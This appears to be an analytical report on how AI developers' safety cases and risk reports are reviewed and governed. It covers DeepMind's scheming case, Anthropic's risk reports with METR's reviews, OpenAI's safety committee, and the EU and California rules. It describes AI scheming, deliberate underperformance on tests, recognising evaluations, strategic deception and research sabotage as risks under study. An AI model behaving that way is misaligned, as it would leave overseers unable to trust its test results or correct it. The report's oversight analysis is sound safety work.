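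The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. They praise the case as more open about its structure and weak points than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. They say they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide anything. DeepMind cited the case in the published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests, but the company's safety policy described the approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a real deployment decision, which would be harsh if DeepMind meant the case as research.

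### What a non-specialist could have noticed

Many of the gaps are things DeepMind left undefined, which a reader can find without understanding AI. But all six reviewers had strong scientific or technical backgrounds, so nobody has tested whether a company director could find these gaps. The right-hand column below is therefore an estimate.

| Gap the reviewers found | What it would take to notice it |
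|---|---|
| DeepMind does not define "severe harm" | Asking how many deaths or how much money would count |
| The top claim covers any severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming | Comparing the top box of the diagram with the text |
| "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Asking who will use the model, and for what |
| The evidence labelled "threat modelling and examples" is one short paragraph | Looking it up |
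| DeepMind lists doubts but does not explain why the remaining risk is acceptable | Asking who accepted each doubt, and why |
| Nine of the eleven awareness tests follow one pattern | Reading the tests side by side, probably with help |
| The tests leave out most of the system around the model | Knowing how companies build AI agents |
| The model may have done badly on purpose | Little, since DeepMind mentions it, but judging how likely it is takes a specialist |

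DeepMind's safety case leaves important terms undefined, including "severe harm". The reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without a shared definition, two directors could both accept DeepMind's claim but understand it differently, one thinking of a billion-dollar loss and the other of the end of civilisation.

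A non-specialist might also have challenged the comparison with employees. DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But faulty software has caused large losses without anyone acting stealthily. Barrett's team points to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Another example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty code sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes.

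The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the claim as DeepMind wrote it. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold. Neither accident shows that a model could do such damage deliberately and keep it hidden, so a defender of the case could narrow the claim to scheming. But the reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind.

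Between them, the reviewers had spotted many of the problems on first reading. Their early lists also included some points that the later analysis never developed, such as that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might be able to do it in part. The reviewers think that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. A board could do the same if it had a few people read the case separately and then compare notes, and if it were willing to send the case back.

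### Whether the tests measure the abilities they name

Judging the tests takes more knowledge. For each result, Barrett's team asked whether it would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. A model without stealth should fail a stealth test, but a stealthy model that is bad at planning might fail it too. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably pass these particular tests. They found only weak support for the claim a board cares about, that the model lacked the abilities in real use.

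The number of awareness tests makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In nine of the eleven, the model has to notice that it can't finish the task without changing its own settings. The other two each check something different, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with situational awareness would still fail any one test 60% of the time because the test is too narrow or awkward. It would fail eleven independent tests about 0.4% of the time (0.6¹¹), so failing them all would be strong evidence against awareness. Failing three independent tests would be much weaker evidence, because the same model would do so about 22% of the time (0.6³).

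The reviewers found that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. A third required so many skills besides stealth that a failure was hard to interpret. They thought the remaining two provided weak evidence against the claim. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time, although the test may measure persuasion more than stealth. DeepMind called some of its pass marks somewhat arbitrary and warned readers not to trust the human scores too much.

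According to Barrett's team, DeepMind tested only the model, which is one of eleven components in the team's diagram of a working AI system. The others include the model's memory, its tools, the software that monitors it and the people who approve its actions. The rest of the system can supply information that the model could not have worked out alone, so testing the model by itself may understate what the whole system can do. This criticism may be slightly too strong for later tests, since Google ran Gemini 3 Pro with added software that helped it plan and reflect, though that setup was still far from a full deployment.

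The case for Model M has a similar weakness, since nothing in it connects the hacking tasks with real break-ins. DeepMind at least claims that its tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming, but the reviewers complain that it attached evidence directly to that claim, with no argument connecting the two. Anybody can see that the argument is missing, but only someone who knows how such tests work can say whether a good one exists.

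### Whether a model behaves differently when tested

Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model tried to pass. DeepMind lists deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, as a possible flaw in its results, and Barrett's team objects that the safety case still treats those results as reliable. The problem is nearly circular for awareness tests, because a model that knew it was taking one would have the ability the test is meant to measure, and could hide it.

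For Gemini 2.5 Pro this was probably a modest worry. A model that often fails to notice plain facts about its own set-up seems unlikely to have worked out what its testers were after and fooled them consistently. But that argument gets weaker as models improve. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, expects the most capable models to realise increasingly often that they are being evaluated, which makes the evaluations less useful. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the scenario as a puzzle and behave worse.

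A board can ask whether anybody checked for this, but it will need help with the answer. Specialists might look for signs of awareness inside the model, or use methods that try to bring out abilities it is not showing. Barrett's team found neither check in the DeepMind case. Google has since made the subject a regular part of its reporting. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

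### The complaint from safety engineering

In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues criticised frontier AI safety cases in general for departing from established practice. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their record in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is no reason to adopt safety cases for AI unless researchers also adopt the methods those industries use.

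Their main criticism is that the work that normally comes before the argument is missing. Safety engineers list the hazards, try to remove each one, reduce the risk of those they can't remove, and record who accepted the remaining risk. The safety case then explains that work. If a developer tests a finished model and finds no dangerous ability, it has shown only that its tests did not find one. DeepMind's case fits this description fairly well. It has three narrative threat models, but Barrett's team found no hazard log, no target for reducing the risk and no summary of the risk that remained.

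Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative in GSN. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophe, and the argument addresses two dangers: knowledge useful for weapons, and a model that only appears to share its developers' goals. For each danger, it describes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on various systems, so the sketch shows what a fuller case might look like but not whether any company could complete one.

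AI researchers had already raised their own objections to safety cases. Feakins and colleagues discuss one critic who thinks the approach has bad "epistemic effects" and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. They also discuss Bowen and colleagues, who worry that a developer could produce one convincing case and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues answer both by pointing out that other industries expect a safety case to be maintained throughout a system's life. This is a fair account of the rules, but an organisation can have such rules and still treat the document as paperwork, as happened with the Nimrod.

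A better defence of DeepMind's approach is that an argument from inability should need less history than other safety arguments, because if a model truly cannot do something, it hardly matters how its developers trained it. But the argument then depends entirely on the tests. Barrett's team also thinks that test results are not enough without evidence about the company, such as how it controls changes to a model after testing and whether the model could interfere with the testing software. AI developers also face a problem that aircraft makers don't, because they keep trying to make their models more capable in the year after an assessment, which increases the hazard.

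### How quickly inability expires

AI developers want models that plan well, understand people and know what situation they are in, because such models are more useful. These same improvements weaken the argument that a model is safe because it is unable to scheme. DeepMind's case covered only the tested models' immediate successors, and only for about four months. The outside review took three months, so even if it had begun on the day of publication, a board would have had about one month to use the findings.

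The reviewers would prefer a measurable condition for when the safety case expires. For example, a developer might have to redo the case when it updates the model, when test scores jump, or when the model gets new tools or users. A director doesn't need technical training to ask for a list of such conditions, or to ask what result would have changed the developer's mind.

Google says its original conclusion also holds for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. It repeated the tests and reported in November 2025 that the model solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests (elsewhere, the same document lists five stealth tests). Gemini 3 Pro did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in many cases it scored lower. Google had run the tests on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and expected the final version to perform about as well. Google set no explicit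 criteria for how much risk to accept in this area, so a reader can't tell how many solved tests would have been too many.

By then the conclusion also mattered more, because outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's specialists judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. Other outside testers found the model better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though still unreliable at complicated sabotage. Google later reported gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro as well, but considered its performance too inconsistent to reach the level of concern.

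Google now has a policy for models to which the inability argument no longer applies. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it has enough of both abilities that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Google then promises to assess the risk periodically, including the risk from important uses inside the company. It requires a safety case only at higher "critical" levels, which concern how far a model can speed up or automate AI research. A model could therefore reach the tracked level, where the inability argument no longer applies, without Google having to write a new safety case.

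The framework's threshold is also lower than the one in the original 2025 case. In the 2025 case, a model must be as stealthy as the most skilled humans before it can cause severe harm, while the framework refers to the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms". The framework's threshold is lower partly because the tracked level is meant to catch harm that is significant but not yet severe. A director who knew only the 2025 case might assume that Google would start to worry only when a model was as stealthy as the most skilled human saboteur.

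Above the tracked level, Google can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations. That judgment requires evidence about what the model would choose to do, which the inability argument did not need. Tests of a model's inclinations are especially vulnerable to a model that knows it is being tested, because a model with bad intentions could pass by behaving well until the test ends.

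## Anthropic's risk reports and the people who must act on them

Barrett's team could not tell whether DeepMind had ever used its scheming safety case to decide anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its risk reports and its rules for approving them, so outsiders can follow a report from the researchers who write it to the directors who receive it. They can also read reviews by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It is harder to find out whether the directors understand the reports.

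### The 2025 pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that Claude models would act on goals of their own and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible". *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people. The work produced about 60 pages of prose covering nine representative routes to catastrophe.

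DeepMind had published its scheming case in May, so "first" is debatable. But Anthropic's researchers were writing about models that staff and customers already used, and they could not rely on the models' inability, as DeepMind did. Bowman says that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. A developer might hope to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe, wouldn't try to, or couldn't get past the safeguards, but Bowman found that this division works poorly for today's models. Readers therefore have to weigh several partial reassurances together, which is harder than checking one.

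No director needed the report to decide on a release. Claude Opus 4, its main subject, had been on sale since May 2025, and Anthropic finished the report on 26 October, using evidence up to 20 August. Anthropic (2025) called it a pilot that was "not currently load-bearing", because company policy required such reports only for models more capable than Opus 4. The report's conclusion also covered future models, but only within a stated scope.

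Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its sabotage risk report, but METR saw drafts with and without that text, along with other materials. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Opus 4 was very low.

### A conclusion METR accepted and an argument it did not

METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with varying access:

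| METR's review | What it covered | What METR had beyond the public text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The pilot report | Unredacted drafts and other materials |
| March 2026 | A sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | The section on automated research in the February 2026 report | A draft of the internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
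| October 2026 | The section on misalignment in the August 2026 report | Anthropic's internal version of the report |

The May review is the most useful for a director. In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. For example, METR considered a survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence.

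The outside reviewers agreed with the report's conclusion, but METR tests Claude models itself, so it presumably had its own reasons to think the conclusion was true. A director with no such evidence had to rely on the report's argument. Asking whether METR would have accepted the conclusion from the report alone would have been more useful than asking only whether the reviewers agreed.

The same review shows why counting redactions is a poor way to judge openness. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in that section. But METR points out that the argument relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's work. Readers of the Opus 4.6 report, by contrast, could at least see that five passages were missing.

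METR published two versions of the May review and recommended the original, which assesses the report as METR first received it. It had also published two versions of its March review, because Anthropic sent it a revised report on 3 March (METR, 2026). Revising a report during a review probably improves it, but directors who see only the final text can't tell what was wrong with the earlier draft. They would need both versions of the report, or a list of the reviewers' objections with the author's response to each.

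METR had less information for its October 2026 review, which it based solely on the internal report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. The company made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The veto still makes the published review slightly less informative, because the public might never have heard of the review if Anthropic had blocked it. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

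### Eight claims in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the company's models as they stood on 15 July. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), about three times the length of the pilot. The report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

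Anthropic's main change was to raise its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The risk had already risen in April, when Anthropic called it "very low, but higher than for previous models" in a report on the model Mythos Preview. A director who saw only the ratings would have learned of that increase four months late.

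Anthropic sets out the misalignment argument in prose under eight numbered claims. In the table below, "pervasive" misalignment means bad goals that affect a model's behaviour generally, and "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in some situations. The page counts come from the contents list and are approximate.

| Claim, in brief | Pages |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | 9 |
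| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | 3 |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | 12 |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | 2 |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | 10 |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Under 1 |
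| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | 2 |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately is low | Under 1 |

If Claim 3 is wrong and a model has had dangerous goals all along without anyone noticing, the company would depend on the model being bad at acting covertly (Claim 1) and on safeguards that Anthropic considers only "somewhat likely" to work (Claim 6). Claim 6 takes up less than a page, which may be enough because the ten pages on Claim 5 describe many of the same safeguards. But a director could reasonably ask why Anthropic is less confident in them in Claim 6.

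Claim 3 has four supports: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the new models, and tests of how they behave. Anthropic thinks each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". This reasoning is sound if the supports are reasonably independent.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on that. Experience with earlier models leads a reader to put the chance of hidden misalignment at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each of the other three results is half as likely if the model is misaligned as if it isn't, so each one halves the odds. If the three results are independent, they reduce the odds to 1 to 32, a chance of about 3%. If a single blind spot could explain all three, they count as one result, and the odds fall only to 1 to 8, or about 11%.

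Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument, including a possible blind spot of this kind, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The others are that models may have stronger covert abilities than it thinks, that abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as models grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. These limitations are more useful to a director than a general warning that the science is uncertain, because the director can match each one to a claim. For example, if models did have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic thinks, Claim 1 would fail.

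Claim 7 is that Anthropic has thought of the right dangers. Model M's developer assumed that it had done so for its own model. Anthropic at least argues for the claim, though two pages is short for a claim on which all the others depend.

The report also contains about two pages headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Directors should not count this review as independent advice, because the report is about whether Claude models might be hiding something. Even so, an AI system may well catch errors that tired authors miss.

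### What the public could not see

Anthropic removed material from the August report too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident whose details are redacted. Anthropic's stated reasons for removing text include legal duties, trade secrets, privacy and public safety. It promises to say whenever it removes text and aims to explain why briefly.

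The Next Web's headline refers to Anthropic's disclosure that it had handled 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters. The August report also downgraded a safety verdict that Anthropic had reached in February. A director could have understood every step of the argument in February and still reached a conclusion that the company later revised. Asking "Does this filter cover everyone who uses the model, including contractors?" might have helped, but only if the person answering knew the answer.

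### Who can approve or stop a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out who handles a risk report. The framework is voluntary, though laws in some places now impose separate duties. The current version took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues, and usually also from outsiders they trust. The report then goes to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

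| Who | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The report, internal criticism and any outside comments available | Approve the report and decide on development and release |
| Board of directors | The approved report, the decision and the internal criticism | Approve changes to the policy; approve a report in one special case |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same, plus regular briefings | Request an outside review; approve the choice of reviewers; approve a report in the same special case |
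| At least 200 employees | The unredacted report | Raise concerns, anonymously if they wish |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people who hold no shares in Anthropic but can elect a majority of its board. Its members advise the company's leaders on major decisions.

Ordinarily, then, the board and the Trust learn of a decision after executives have made it. A board can normally overrule or replace a chief executive, and the Trust can elect different directors, but the policy does not require a release to wait for either of them.

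The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report in one special case, when Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and wants to go ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. Requiring approval here seems sensible, because a company under commercial pressure will find it easy to believe that its competitors are just as dangerous. But it also gives the directors more to judge, since they would have to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its rivals as well as decide whether the safety argument holds.

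The timing rules also weaken the board's position. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, not with each new model. If the company judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it then has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may already be using the model. Anthropic considers a misalignment catastrophe more likely to come from its own use of its models than from customers' use, so a board that waited for a release decision before looking at the argument could miss the period of greatest risk.

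Outside reviewers' comments may also arrive too late to help. Under the policy's full review process, Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, then asks for their comments within 30 days. Directors could therefore have the report for up to 37 days before they see independent criticism of it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review first, and may later require this.

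A full review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusion. A model counts as highly capable if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. The Trust can ask for a review before then, under a power added to the policy in April (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust had not done so when the August report came out, according to The Next Web and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The trustees may have had good reasons, such as knowing that METR was already at work.

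The policy's terms for a full review are better than those METR worked under in October 2026. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish whatever they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review. The policy also bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. Anthropic also promises a separate, roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. That check could confirm that the board received a report, but it does not cover the report's quality.

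### The directors and trustees

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held the board's seven seats in October 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, represented common shareholders. Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist, represented investors with preferred shares. The Trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft chief financial officer Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, a physician who became head of the drug company Novartis. The Trust's fourth seat was empty.

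With six directors, the board can tie three to three, and the chief executive then has the deciding vote. If a report needed the board's approval and the Trust's three directors voted against it, the chief executive, who had already approved the report, could break the tie in its favour. The Trust would still have to approve the report itself, so the empty seat would not remove the check entirely.

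Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the Trust had four members and one vacancy in October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke is an economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, who had just joined, is a Harvard astrophysicist and a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology.

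Stubbs is probably the trustee best prepared to judge the evidence in a risk report. He has written about how to reproduce AI-assisted research when models give different answers to the same question, and a similar problem affects safety tests. But he joined two months after the August report. Bernanke had joined in July, but Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar then left to become an Anthropic executive, which reduced the Trust to three people by the end of August.

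The directors and trustees are accomplished, and some have relevant experience. The head of a drug company, for instance, has to deal with evidence that a product is safe enough to sell. But apart from Dario Amodei, none of them is known mainly for AI research.

### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI gives a group of directors more direct power over releases. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, with Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

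Under OpenAI's announced arrangement, executives brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and the committee can delay a release until the executives address its concerns. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California preserved a power to halt releases when the company restructured in October 2025. Anthropic's policy gives its board and the Trust a comparable say only in the special case.

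The committee's chair is also a specialist in the subject, which makes it easier to ask searching questions about a test. But the committee, like Anthropic's board, gets much of its information from the people whose work it oversees. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and advises executives, who make the decision. The committee can then review that decision. Because overseers depend on insiders in this way, the right of Anthropic's Trust to request an outside review of a report is valuable, provided the Trust uses it.

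### What outsiders can learn about directors' understanding

Directors' careers show only what the directors might be able to understand. To judge what they did understand, outsiders would need to know how long they had a report, what they asked and whether any decision changed as a result.

Anthropic's policy does not set a minimum time for directors to read a report. The executive summary of findings takes up about four pages, according to the contents list. At two minutes a page, a director could read it in eight minutes but would need more than six hours for all 186 pages. A director who read only the summary might know the misalignment rating but not how little space Claim 6 gets.

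The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to publish directors' questions or the answers. It requires the company to pass internal criticism to the board and the Trust, which gives them a good starting point for questions, but it doesn't specify what they should do with it. The published METR reviews cover the reports and don't assess the directors. An announcement by Anthropic that it has followed its procedure is therefore no evidence either way about whether anyone on the board could explain the argument. The Nimrod signatures were just as uninformative until an inquiry asked the signatories what they had read.

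A decision by Anthropic not to release a model would be evidence of its directors' understanding only if the company also said who had proposed the release, who had objected and on what grounds. Anthropic has said that it does not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that it describes as more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest at the time. A director may have read the August report and objected, but thezvi suggests other plausible reasons, including that Model 2 is specialised for internal work or that releasing it would help competitors move faster.

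OpenAI's committee has been no more forthcoming. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had reduced certain risks. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

Some confidentiality is reasonable, since directors may ask fewer questions if they expect them to be published. A company could still publish a short summary with each report, without naming directors, giving the number of days they had the text, the main points they challenged and what changed. Anthropic already discloses that each redaction exists without revealing the text, and it could do the same for directors' objections.

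## What the European Union and California ask companies to submit

Government officials mostly depend on the documents that companies send them, while company directors can question the people who ran the safety tests. In the European Union, a company that follows the official code of practice has to argue that its model's risks are acceptable and give regulators the evidence. California requires companies to publish how they assess risk and a summary of what they found, but no state official has to decide whether the argument is sound.

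### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risk", roughly large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. The law presumes this risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, these companies must test their models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Act does not specify how a company should show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

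The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter for the European Commission, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces it as the *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that doesn't sign can comply with the Act by "alternative adequate means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so the duty to write a reasoned argument comes from the Code and not directly from the Act.

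Companies that sign send a framework and a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework describes how the company manages risk in general. The Model Report is much closer to a safety case. The table applies the main requirements for a Model Report to the imaginary Model M. Its developer claimed that the model gives unskilled attackers no significant help because it solved only 4 of 50 hacking tasks.

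| What a Model Report must contain | What Model M's developer might have to add |
|---|---|
| A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including a safety margin | Why 4 out of 50 is low enough, and how far the true figure could be above it |
| The foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail | Customers connect the model to better hacking tools |
| How the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced it | Who approved the release, and what the outside testers' doubts changed |
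| All relevant test results, how the testers got them, and at least five random samples from each test | How many attempts the model had at each task, with five transcripts |
| Assumptions about how people will use the model | Customers can reach it only through the paid service |
| Any available reports by outside evaluators | The full reports on the weapons filter and the attempted theft |

The Code also requires testers to try at least as hard as a real attacker would to bring out the model's abilities, and the company must ensure that the results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. One way to do this is to document how the test differs from real conditions. Model M's case leaves out this step. But the Code doesn't require a diagram, or a separate claim for each step of the reasoning, so a company could cover the step in one vague sentence deep in a long document.

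The Code also does not set a common level of acceptable risk. Each company defines its own measurable levels of dangerous ability, explains how it will use them and justifies the choice. The AI Office therefore has to judge both whether the evidence meets the company's standard and whether that standard is adequate.

Officials get little time to review a model before its release. A company must approve its framework internally at least two weeks before release and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approval, so the office might see it only a week before release. The Model Report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can have up to 15 more business days, provided it first sends an interim report. That report must include the justification but not the full test results. Officials could therefore wait three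 weeks for the full results while customers are already using the model.

For its most capable models, a company must normally update the report every six months, and sooner if something seriously undermines the justification. Each update lists what changed and why. The AI Office receives the full report, except for anything national security laws require the company to remove. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

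### The readers in Brussels

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the safety unit slightly lower, at 36 people. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027.

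The safety unit had no permanent head until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who has worked in digital policy for two decades (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The AI Office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced Abate's appointment and said the panel had recently held its first meeting.

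Forty people are probably enough to read the reports. The Code's drafters assumed that between 5 and 15 companies would be subject to these rules. If 15 companies each sent two updates a year, all as long as Anthropic's 186-page August report, the staff would have 5,580 pages to read. At two minutes a page, that would take 186 hours, or less than five hours per person. Checking the evidence takes far longer. The Code treats 20 business days as a suitable period for most kinds of test, and one report may rest on dozens of tests. The drafters wanted 100 people in the safety unit. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the training threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

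Reviewers' expertise may be a tighter limit than their number. A cybersecurity specialist could competently question how Model M's testers ran the hacking tasks, but might miss a flaw in the evidence about biological weapons. Few people have experience in all three of AI, AI testing and safety assurance, a combination that seemed to help the outside reviewers of DeepMind's case.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, a law that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change these powers, and that companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with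 additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. These requests do not show how well the office can judge the replies.

### What California receives

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on publication instead. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and review it every year. They must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this report includes summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a company can put all this in the system card it would probably publish anyway. Companies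 may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to another law firm, ZwillGen.

California's *SB 53* defines severe harm more clearly than DeepMind did. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But the law does not specify how small the chance of such an incident must be. Each company sets its own thresholds, as under the European Code.

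Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says these summaries are due every three months. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, according to Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains.

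OES mainly deals with emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 doesn't require the office to have a minimum number of AI specialists, to hire outside experts or to judge whether a company's risk assessment is convincing. When a company releases a model, the state doesn't automatically receive anything more detailed than the public does.

The quarterly summaries do cover harm from a company's internal use of its models, which can happen before the company submits a release report. The EU may be able to look at internal use as well. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may apply to models a company never releases. But the Code's deadline for the Model Report depends on the release date, so a company could use a model internally for months before the report is due.

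### When an official does not understand the answer

Suppose an official in the European Union and another in California each read that Model M's risk is acceptable because the model solved only 4 of 50 hacking tasks. Both ask why the tasks are a good guide to real break-ins, and the developer replies with three pages of statistics that neither official can follow.

| What the official might want to do | AI Office | California |
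|---|---|---|
| Demand a clearer answer | Yes, with a deadline and the threat of a fine | SB 53 gives OES no such power |
| Bring in outside experts | Yes, from the scientific panel or elsewhere | SB 53 sets up no procedure for this |
| Test the model | Yes | No power under SB 53 |
| Stop or reverse the release | Yes, on certain grounds | No power under SB 53 |
| Seek a penalty | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation |

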